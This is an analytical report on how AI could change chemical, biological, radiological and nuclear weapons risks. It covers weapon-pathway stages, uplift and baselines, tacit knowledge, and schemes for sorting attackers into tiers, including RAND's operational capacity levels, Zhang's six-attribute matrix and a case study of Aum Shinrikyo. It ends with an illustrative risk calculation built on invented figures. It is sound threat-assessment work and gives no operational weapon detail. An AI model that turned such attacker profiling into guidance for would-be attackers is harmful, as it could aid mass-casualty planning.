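# AI and weapons of mass destruction: which risks matter for which actors, and does nuclear rank lowest?

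## What does it mean to ask which WMD risks AI increases, and for whom?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that can kill or injure people on a very large scale. Governments have spent decades restricting the materials, equipment and knowledge needed to make them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and made a capable AI model widely available, technology leaders have warned that such models could weaken those restrictions. Bajema and Zarka (2025) examined this warning in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency that used interviews, a workshop and a survey of weapons experts. They found that the effect of AI varies with the weapon, the stage of the work and the actor. For example, the same model would help a weapons laboratory in a nuclear-armed state and a lone attacker in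 very different ways.

### The four weapon types

The usual definition of WMD dates from 1948. According to *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a UN commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). One weapon can destroy a whole city, according to UNODA's *Weapons of mass destruction*. Fissile material is scarce and closely guarded, and the civilian work that overlaps with weapons work is mostly confined to the heavily regulated nuclear industry.

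Radiological weapons also use radioactive substances, but the United Nations defines them as weapons that disperse this material without a nuclear explosion. The harm comes from exposure and contamination, so it is far smaller than that of a nuclear blast. Radioactive sources are much more widespread than fissile material because hospitals and industry use them.

Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause illness and death. The harm they could cause varies enormously, because some pathogens are transmissible and can spread far beyond the people first exposed. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that transmissible and non-transmissible agents involve different technical steps, and that a safety test for one is a poor proxy for the other. Much of the relevant technology also has civilian uses, in a fast-growing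 commercial sector of startups, university laboratories and service companies that serve medicine and agriculture.

Chemical weapons harm people through their toxicity. Making them takes precursor chemicals and industrial equipment that also have legitimate uses across the chemical industry. The number of victims depends heavily on how much of the agent reaches people. The Global Governance Forum (2024) attributes their classification as WMD to lasting horror at their use in the First World War and to fear that using them would open the way to biological or nuclear weapons. The WMD category therefore reflects history and law as much as death tolls, and any ranking within it compares dangers of very unequal size.

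### The weapon pathway

Bajema and Zarka divide building and using a WMD into five stages. Research and development produces the knowledge, from basic science to pilot-scale processes. Acquisition secures source materials, specialised equipment and a place to work. Production scales up from small quantities to the amount the weapon requires. Weaponisation turns the material into something usable, which can involve stabilising an agent, fabricating and assembling parts, and testing. Delivery gets the weapon to its target.

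An actor has to complete all five stages. A group has no weapon if it has an excellent design but no material, or if its material degrades before anyone can use it. The stages also require different skills, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an actor has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages and a 1 per cent chance of getting through a fifth. The chance of getting through all five is about 0.66 per cent. If AI makes success at one of the easy stages certain, the overall chance rises only to about 0.73 per cent. If AI instead raises the chance at the hard stage from 1 to 2 per cent, the overall chance doubles. The hard stage is the bottleneck, where most attempts by this actor would fail.

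The numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent, since a team that is competent at one is often competent at others. Still, the calculation shows why a chatbot's impressive answer about early research is, by itself, weak evidence about the risk of an attack. Sceptics also have reason for caution, because a tool that raised the chance of success by a tenth at every stage would raise the overall chance by about 61 per cent, even with the bottleneck still in place.

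### What AI adds

Different actors face different bottlenecks. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are whatever the actor already has, such as expertise, money, materials and facilities, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. The gate's height measures how difficult the harm is to cause, not how many people it would kill.

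Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. For example, a non-expert has received uplift if they can write a workable laboratory plan with a model's help but could not have done so with a search engine. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for novices, but the same comparison can be made for any actor, and CSIS recommends making it separately for novices, experts, organisations and states.

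Raising the ceiling means enabling already skilled actors to do more than anyone could before. For example, a state programme might train its own model on classified data and use it to find a warhead design that its existing methods could not reach. Most public worry concerns novices, but experiments that test only novices cannot detect a higher ceiling.

Both ideas depend on a comparison with the world as it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already accessible. If a model repeats what a standard textbook explains just as well, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the passage looks.

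Measuring how much AI increases a risk requires a baseline, and choosing one is difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's rule for its own models, which counts uplift only "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's baseline consists of textbooks, the internet and existing AI. If a developer compares each new model only with those already on the market, many small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. A baseline fixed at, say, the internet before 2022 would capture the cumulative increase but would attribute to the newest model abilities that its rivals already offer. Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to establish shared baselines, so two findings of "little uplift" may not mean the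 same thing.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced technician may sense that an experiment is going wrong before any instrument shows it, and may be unable to explain how. Bajema and Zarka treat tacit knowledge as a central limit on AI. They argue that a model can write down some of what experts know and suggest fixes when something fails, but cannot supply dexterity or the judgement that comes from repeated failure.

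The experimental evidence so far fits that view, though imperfectly. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts using one of the most capable AI models of its time had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

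Zhang describes OpenAI's written test of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge from August 2025, on which the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. That is a strong result, but a written test covers only the part of the skill that somebody has already put into words. Bajema and Zarka expect the tacit-knowledge barrier to weaken if AI becomes able to direct capable robots, since a machine could then do some of the handling.

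### Capability and intent

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and breaks threat down into actors, their intentions and their capabilities. An actor poses little threat without both the intention and the means to use a WMD, so evidence that AI increases an actor's capabilities is not a forecast of an attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes a model's CBRN capabilities as a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because the same biological competence also serves medical research.

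Bajema and Zarka think much of the writing on AI and biological weapons neglects intent. They observe that information useful for causing biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, but few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Attackers tend to stay with methods they know. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control, and a group that can reach its goal with explosives has little reason to attempt something harder. They therefore want threat assessments to tie a particular actor to a particular weapon and a concrete objective.

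The argument is a good corrective, but it probably separates intent from capability too cleanly. Bajema and Zarka describe would-be builders as weighing costs against benefits. If AI lowers the cost or the chance of failure, some actors who previously ruled out a WMD could reconsider, so a change in capability would change intent. The experts they interviewed widely believed that AI does not alter this calculation for most actors in the biological case, but even one exception could be catastrophic. The historical record also comes almost entirely from before today's AI assistance existed.

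### Three different questions

Discussions of "AI and WMD" often run together questions that concern different people and different safeguards.

One question is whether AI helps someone acquire a weapon, whether that is a state starting a secret programme or a small group trying to make a chemical agent. The weapon pathway and the idea of uplift were developed to answer this question. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models how AI could speed up a nuclear weapons programme. It concludes that design tasks shrink quickly, but that material throughput and physics set hard limits on the speedup.

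Another question is whether AI helps someone attack or steal from an existing facility. Such an attacker needs to understand guards, routines and computer networks, but may need very little weapons science. The *Research Update* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports on 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts. The experts considered the most severe outcomes to be theft of material potentially usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that causes a large release of radiation. They thought AI might help attackers piece together scattered public information about a site, refine their plans or deceive staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara) divides such an attack into target selection, then planning and skill building, then execution.

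The Frontier Model Forum considers nuclear sites better protected against AI-related risks than the biological and cyber domains, because of physical barriers and mature security practices. It calls its findings preliminary and notes that AI companies lack access to much of the sensitive information needed to check them. Theft also matters to acquisition, because a successful thief would skip the stage that stops most actors who seek nuclear weapons.

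The remaining question is whether AI inside military systems makes governments more likely to use weapons they have had for years. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or deploying AI to support command and control, for example in early warning and targeting, and that this could raise the risk of escalation or miscalculation in a crisis. Testing how much a chatbot helps a novice does not measure this risk, because these governments already have the weapons. Military AI may also reduce risk. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect it to improve detection and crisis response as well as to enable more destabilising capabilities.

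### The claim about nuclear weapons

A common view is that AI adds less to nuclear weapons than to any other type of WMD. Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI may not transform nuclear weapons development as dramatically as it might transform biological or chemical weapons. The main reason is that software cannot supply fissile material.

This is a claim about acquisition and marginal risk, so it is compatible with nuclear weapons being the most destructive of the four types and with nuclear war being the greatest overall danger. Bajema and Zarka's study left out radiological weapons, so it cannot show which of the four ranks last. Their survey directed respondents to the fields they knew, and 20 to 42 people answered most core nuclear questions, 29 to 53 the biological ones and 17 to 34 the chemical ones. The comparison therefore rests largely on different specialists judging different weapons,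 and a nuclear engineer and a biologist may not have meant the same thing by a "modest" effect.

For military use, the ranking may well be reversed. Bajema and Zarka single out nuclear weapons as the case where states are already bringing AI into command and control, and they describe nothing comparable for biological weapons.

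## How are potential attackers sorted into tiers?

Before analysts can say that AI gives more uplift to novices than to experts, or to terrorists than to governments, they have to decide who belongs in each group. Some published schemes sort attackers by legal status, some by scientific training, and some by money, people and time, so the same attacker can rank near the top of one scheme and near the bottom of another.

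### States and non-state actors

The simplest scheme separates governments from everybody else. It suits diplomats because arms-control treaties bind governments, while police and intelligence services deal with terrorists and criminals. It also reflects a large difference in means, since only governments have ever built nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka use this division when they warn that, if AI lowered the barriers far enough, terrorist groups could pursue capabilities that only nation-states had before.

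The split also roughly reflects motive. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, notes that states have long been a source of biological risk, with the Soviet Union's huge weapons programme as the main example. But it considers states unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It is more troubled by the "unnerving track record" of attempts by lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups. If that is right, the actors with the greatest means have the least reason to use biological weapons, and ranking actors by capability alone would hide this.

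A drawback of sorting attackers into states and non-state actors is that both categories are very broad. "Non-state actor" covers both a teenager with a laptop and an organisation with thousands of members and its own chemical plant. "State" covers both the United States and a poor government with no nuclear reactors. A finding that AI helps non-state actors could be true of the organisation but not the teenager.

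### Novices, sub-experts and experts

Other schemes sort people by what they know. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley set out three categories in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a book on how expertise and organisation affect weapons programmes. As Zhang summarises them, novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and training in a relevant discipline, but no practical experience of developing weapons. Experts have both the theoretical knowledge and the practical experience.

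The sub-expert category is useful because it separates trained scientists from those with experience of weapons work. Ouagrham-Gormley would call a microbiologist with a doctorate an expert only if that person had such experience, because she regards tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Newspapers and many people who recruit participants for AI safety tests would require only the doctorate. If she is right, many trained scientists are further from being able to make a weapon than their degrees suggest.

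An explainer on AI and biological risk from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also sorts users by scientific skill. Its "scientifically naive" users have little or no scientific knowledge or laboratory experience. CSET expects them to attempt a known pathogen or toxin rather than a new or modified one, with or without AI. It also finds that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, so even people in a low tier pose some risk. Believing that a chatbot makes the work easier could, CSET adds, motivate people who had assumed they were incapable of making biological weapons.

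Such schemes sort attackers by skill alone. A sub-expert at a well-equipped institute gets the same label as one working in a rented flat, although their chances of producing anything are very different.

### Five levels of operational capacity

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sorts potential attackers into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. The factors it uses include money, people and time. The report covers how AI companies can stop attackers from stealing their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. AI companies and policy analysts now use the scale widely.

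| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
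| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels classify operations, not the actors behind them. A skilled hacker group that makes a casual, untargeted attack operates at OC2, even if it is capable of more. A powerful government runs most of its operations at OC4 and reserves OC5 for a handful. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

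Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, because real attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. It chose a single scale because companies need to match stronger security to more capable attackers. It advises readers to find the level that best fits the operation they fear and then adjust. The scale was still in use in 2026, when *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the definitions word for word and applied them to the theft of research ideas.

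The levels are hard to apply to WMD because they measure the ability to steal data. An OC2 hacker and an experienced virologist may have none of each other's skills. The scale fits best when the attack is itself a break-in, such as theft of a model or a cyberattack on a nuclear site. Google DeepMind separates the two kinds of ability in its 2025 safety policy, where it judges that the actors who would gain the most CBRN uplift are unlikely to threaten its models at the OC3 level.

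The budgets also need careful interpretation. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's cost can mislead for states, because a government that has already paid for its tools and staff can mount one more attack cheaply. The same is probably true of weapons work, since a state with laboratories and trained staff could start a new project for far less than a group starting from nothing.

### Individuals, groups and skill with AI

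None of these schemes covers how well an attacker can use AI. Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson (2024) made that central to a study of biological misuse for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zhang, they separated individuals from groups, then graded each on the ability to do AI research, train large models, customise existing models, and do biological research.

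Three of the four grades therefore concern AI. This makes sense if the threat is misuse of a model, because the attacker's skill with AI affects how much help the model gives. A good biologist who can only type questions into a chatbot gets only the answers the company allows. Someone who can customise a model might remove its safeguards or train it further on specialist data. Zhang finds the scheme valuable but limited to one domain, and he set out to build one that would work for every CBRN weapon and for cyberattacks.

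### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, replaces the single scale with a matrix. An assessor rates an attacker separately on six attributes. Technical sophistication means skill with AI, while prior domain knowledge means expertise in the relevant weapon or in hacking. Organisational capacity is the network of people around the attacker. Infrastructure covers the equipment and facilities the attacker already has, and financial capacity covers what the attacker could buy. Time horizon is the period from the first preparation to the end of the attempt.

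| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts AI through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: changes model weights directly | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: does the work and solves problems independently | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
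| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person, or two to four, doing everything | Group: about 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | Specialised: 12 to 30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, formal knowledge management |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: self-controlled, purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large-scale, sustained facilities | None |
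| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

The matrix has 29 tiers, which allow 12,500 different profiles. Zhang borrowed the cut-offs from existing research where he could, so their quality varies.

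The tiers for skill with AI come from STIX, a standard language that governments and companies use to share information about cyber threats. Its levels range from attackers who use tools without understanding them to those who discover unknown weaknesses. Zhang rewrote these levels for AI and checked them against university and online courses.

Zhang drew on two sources for domain knowledge: the Dreyfus model of skill, which has five stages from novice to expert, and the sociologist Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge. Collins distinguishes tacit knowledge that someone could in principle write down, bodily skill, and skill gained only by belonging to a community of practitioners. Reading alone therefore takes an attacker only part of the way up the scale. Zhang also mapped Ouagrham-Gormley's three categories onto his five tiers.

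The organisational tiers are based mainly on Joshua Kilberg's 2012 study of 254 cases from a global database of terrorism between 1970 and 2007. Each step adds one property: leadership, then specialised roles, then central command, then an institutional memory that survives when individuals leave. Zhang added the top tier because Kilberg's model did not cover organisations that complex.

Infrastructure has only four tiers, based on access, control and scale. Someone who works in a university laboratory has privileged access, but the university can withdraw it. The owner of a private laboratory ranks higher because they control it. Above that level, infrastructure is ranked only by size.

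The financial tiers have the most concrete evidence. Zhang used Emilie Oftedal's 2015 study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which places them only in the Moderate tier. His main historical example for the top tier is a single non-state case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and he calls that tier a preliminary attempt.

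For time, he used a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, 272 of which had usable dates. Planning took less than a day in about one in twenty of those 272 cases and more than 285 days in a quarter. For cyberattacks, he used figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. He concedes that preparation for a bombing and time inside a network are different phases of an attack, and treats both sets of figures only as rough guides.

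The tiers separate cheap, quick plots from one another much better than they separate serious weapons programmes, because most of the evidence in these sources concerns conventional terrorism and cybercrime. At least a quarter of the American cases with usable dates would already reach the top tier for time. A group with $11 million and seven months would share the top tiers for money and time with a nuclear-armed state, although RAND's OC5 budget is about a hundred times that amount. An analyst comparing a terrorist group with a government would have to add tiers, which the matrix permits.

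The matrix also leaves out intent. Its attributes cover only capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, so a reader can't tell from a full profile how many such people exist or whether any of them wants a weapon.

### The radicalised graduate researcher

Zhang illustrates the matrix with an invented attacker, a radicalised individual with graduate training in microbiology. This person works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, has little money, and has pursued the goal for several months. The profile reads as follows:

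| Attribute | Tier |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2, Intermediate |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3, Educated |
| Organisational capacity | 1, Siloed |
| Operational infrastructure | 2, Privileged |
| Financial capacity | 1, Minimal |
| Time horizon | 4, Sustained |

This attacker already knows much of what a chatbot could explain, so AI adds little by teaching. It might add more by helping to plan and organise the work. Zhang concludes that a test for this threat should use expert participants, such as doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, and set planning tasks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision). A quiz on biological facts, or a trial with second-year undergraduates, would test a different threat.

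He contrasts the researcher with a five-person criminal group planning cyberattacks. The group is better at using AI and has more money and infrastructure, but it knows less about its targets and wants a result within a week. AI is most useful to the group for filling gaps in its knowledge. The researcher and the group call for different tests, which would be missed if both were described only as "moderately capable actors".

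Tests could also reflect the attacker's other attributes. Testers could give the AI model hints in place of the attacker's own knowledge, so that it does not fail at a step the attacker could do unaided. They could run several sessions with different people in different roles to represent an organised group, and spend more on computing to represent a well-funded attacker. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on cyber tasks were higher with larger computing budgets, which suggests that tests with small budgets have underestimated what attackers could do.

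However, Zhang puts the researcher in this example in the wrong tier for technical sophistication. He says the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which matches tier 1, but assigns tier 2, which requires running and controlling a model. The error is small, but the scheme is meant to be consistent, and if its designer can misplace his own example, two companies may well place the same attacker in different tiers. Zhang assessed the matrix himself against a published list of criteria for good taxonomies. A trial with independent assessors would be a stronger test.

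### Testing the schemes on Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is a good test for any set of tiers because it pursued several types of WMD with very different results. The group grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and gradually came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse.

Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Zhang estimates that its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent, cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Much of what is known about the cult's biological work comes from interviews with its members that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so his account does not independently confirm it.

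The cult's chemical programme made small quantities of several agents and larger quantities of sarin, which the cult used to kill and injure people on several occasions. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Muir, 1999) describes the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway as the first use of such a weapon by a non-state group.

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The cult produced large volumes of material and released it in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993, but even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. Bleek argues that the cult most likely never obtained harmful strains, and that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had. Because of these failures, the cult's leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

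Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear effort barely began. The cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, which Bleek mentions alongside the cult's interest in earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons* reports that the cult recruited about 300 scientists with degrees in medicine, biochemistry, biology and genetic engineering, and suggests their specialties may have steered it away from nuclear weapons. That is plausible but speculative, and obtaining fissile material would have been a serious obstacle whatever the scientists had studied.

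The state/non-state split puts Aum with lone attackers, which badly understates its resources. Ouagrham-Gormley's categories fit it better. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology, but he had no practical experience with bacteria. That makes him a sub-expert, and the programme's outcome is what one would expect from her argument.

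RAND's levels give conflicting answers about where the cult belongs. OC3's examples include well-resourced terrorist organisations, but the cult's $69 million is far above the OC3 budget and even above the OC4 budget. Yet the cult had none of the state resources that define OC4. The comparison is loose, since RAND's budgets are for a single operation and the $69 million was for a whole programme. It still shows that an attacker's money and its other resources can point to different levels.

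On Zhang's matrix, Aum would reach the top tier for money and time and at least the third tier for infrastructure. For organisation, an assessor could defend either tier 2 or tier 5. The cult had thousands of members, but Bleek says that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing it.

Almost none of these scores would change between Aum's chemical and biological programmes, which had the same leaders, wealth and organisation. Only domain knowledge could differ, because Zhang defines it separately for each type of weapon. That difference mattered because, according to Bleek, specialised tacit knowledge is especially important for growing and handling living organisms, and less so for chemical weapons. An actor therefore needs a separate profile for each type of weapon, since a label such as "high-capability group"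 would have fit Aum's chemical work but not its biological work.

The matrix also gives too little weight to materials. Zhang lists "regulated materials" among the resources of a tier 2 actor with privileged access. That category could include both a radioactive source in a hospital and highly enriched uranium, which is far harder to obtain. Aum's lack of fissile material was the most important fact about it in the nuclear case, but the matrix has no separate place to record this.

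The schemes also don't measure whether an organisation is well run. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) found that fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership held back the cult's engineering. Bleek likewise thinks its biological weapons work failed as much because of bungling as because the task was inherently difficult, and warns that a later group could be more competent. A larger organisation can be worse at weapons work than a small one if its leader ignores technical problems. AI advice would probably have helped Aum only to the extent that its leaders were willing to take it.

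### Insiders and state-sponsored groups

Some attackers do not fit neatly into any tier. A group that works for a government may receive money, training and protection without belonging to the state. An employee of a weapons laboratory may act alone with little money but have access to equipment and materials that most terrorist groups could never obtain.

RAND sorts potential attackers by the resources available to them. It places many state-sponsored hacker groups at OC4 because they can draw on state resources. It places insiders at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. This system is sensible for a company deciding how much to spend on security, but less helpful for estimating uplift. For example, a disgruntled weapons scientist and a criminal syndicate are both at OC3, but an AI model that explained basic laboratory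 science would be useless to the scientist and might be useful to the syndicate.

Zhang describes attackers without reference to identity or affiliation, which makes insiders easy to record. A rogue weapons scientist, for example, would score high for knowledge and access but low for organisation and money. Sponsored groups are harder to place, because a sponsor can quickly change a group's profile by providing money, a facility or even material that the group could not have obtained by itself. Zhang allows assessors to give a range of tiers when they are uncertain. It might be clearer to write two profiles, one with the sponsor's help and one without it, to show what the sponsor contributes.

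### Profiles that have no single order

Policymakers often want to know which of two actors is more dangerous. Unlike a single scale, which always ranks them, a profile with six attributes often leaves the question open. One attacker is clearly more capable than another only if they score at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. Neither of Zhang's two examples is clearly more capable, because the graduate researcher scores higher for knowledge and time, while the criminal group scores higher for the other four attributes.

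A ranking based on the sum of the tiers, with 13 points for the researcher and 15 for the group, would mean very little. It would treat the step from $900 to $2,000 as equal to the step from following a protocol to planning an approach. It would also let a surplus in one attribute make up for a complete lack of another. Money can sometimes replace skill, because a rich group can hire people, but patience cannot replace fissile material. Zhang therefore says that no single attribute should determine the overall risk, and offers no formula for combining them.

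RAND defends a single scale on practical grounds, because companies cannot design a separate security system for every possible attacker but can plan for a few well-defined levels. This works as long as attackers' attributes usually rise together, as they do when a government has more money, staff and better facilities than a criminal group. The scale fails for insiders, the graduate researcher and Aum, whose attributes are uneven.

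Zhang argues for a shared set of attributes by analogy with financial ratings. A 2022 study of six major agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record found that the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 38 per cent of the divergence to the agencies' choice of different attributes. AI companies that describe attackers in their own terms could easily diverge in the same way. Most of the agencies' divergence had other causes, though, so AI companies that shared a matrix could still disagree about where an attacker belongs in it and which attribute matters most.

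### When AI moves an actor up a tier

Tiers could also mislead if AI changes what people in them can do. A novice with a capable AI agent might be able to work like a trained scientist, or even a small team, and an assessor who still treated that person as a novice would underestimate the danger.

How far this can happen depends partly on tacit knowledge. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes that it is much of a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The paper reports that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate instructions, and warns that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects language models and open biological tools to replace some of the know-how that used to take decades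 of experience.

The Norwegian case is evidence that a determined individual can complete difficult chemical work, but it is much weaker evidence that one could do the same with living organisms. Bleek notes that the manifesto of the terrorist, Anders Behring Breivik, also advocated biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the biological agent or the ability to produce it. Aum shows a similar contrast between chemical and biological work. Neither case involved modern AI, so they cannot show how much an AI agent would narrow that gap.

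Zhang's definition of prior domain knowledge as the expertise an actor has independently of AI partly answers the objection. The tier is then a baseline, and an evaluation should measure any movement from it as uplift. Assessors have to keep the baseline fixed as models improve.

The same answer does not work for every attribute. Technical sophistication means skill with AI, but an AI agent can increasingly supply that skill by installing a model or building a workflow for someone who could not do so alone. Organisational capacity is measured by the number of people, which indicates how much work a group can divide up, but one person can now divide research and planning among several agents. Time horizons may also shrink. Zhang included separate tiers for under a day and under a week because he expects AI to speed up attacks.

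Infrastructure should change much less. An agent may help someone find a laboratory, plan how to use it or raise money for it, but that person still has to obtain the equipment and materials. Even if AI enabled the graduate researcher to plan as well as a team of ten, the researcher would still have only one shared laboratory, where colleagues might notice what was going on.

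## How do tiers become a ranking of risks?

A tier describes what an attacker can do. To rank risks, an analyst also has to estimate how many such attackers try each year, how often they succeed, and how many people die when they do. Anyone who claims that AI adds more to biological than to nuclear risk has implicitly made these estimates, even if they state only labels such as "high" and "low".

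### The calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the calculation out as part of a proposal for minimum safety thresholds that all AI companies could share. Adapted to weapons, it is:

> Expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of passing every stage × expected deaths per success

The chance of passing every stage is the product of the chances at each stage. AI's contribution is the risk with AI minus the risk without it. AI could add to the risk by encouraging more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making a successful attack deadlier.

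Each stage needs a conditional probability, which is the chance that attackers who have passed the earlier stages will also pass this one. Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying these probabilities follows the chain rule of probability, so the stages do not have to be independent.

An analyst can misjudge risk by multiplying probabilities averaged across very different attackers. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of two stages, while the other half have a 0.1 chance at each. Multiplying the average chance at each stage, 0.5, suggests that a quarter of the groups will pass both. The true share is 41 per cent, because nine in ten of the groups that pass the first stage are competent. Estimating each tier separately reduces this error. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not vary the stage probabilities by tier.

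The analyst also chooses how many stages to count. Dividing the work into 20 steps, each with an even chance of success, gives an overall chance of about one in a million, while dividing the same work into five such steps gives one in 32.

Some stages have alternative routes. An attacker might steal, buy or produce a material, and only one of these has to work. If two independent routes have chances *p* and *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). An AI model that opened a new route could therefore matter as much as one that improved an old route.

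### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of real risks. The example reduces the weapon pathway to three stages and assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. Where AI changes a figure, the table gives the value without AI, then the value with it.

| Attacker and weapon | Attempts a year | Knowledge | Material or production | Delivery | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
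|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state, biological | 1 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.15 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 20 → 60 |
| Non-state, nuclear | 1 | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1.5 → 3 |
| State, biological | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 54 → 72 |
| State, nuclear | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.35 | 0.9 | 50,000 | 540 → 630 |

The estimated deaths for states account for the chance that the government ever uses the weapon. Most governments that build a nuclear arsenal hope never to use it, so the estimate for nuclear weapons is lower for a state than for a terrorist group, which would presumably build a bomb to use it.

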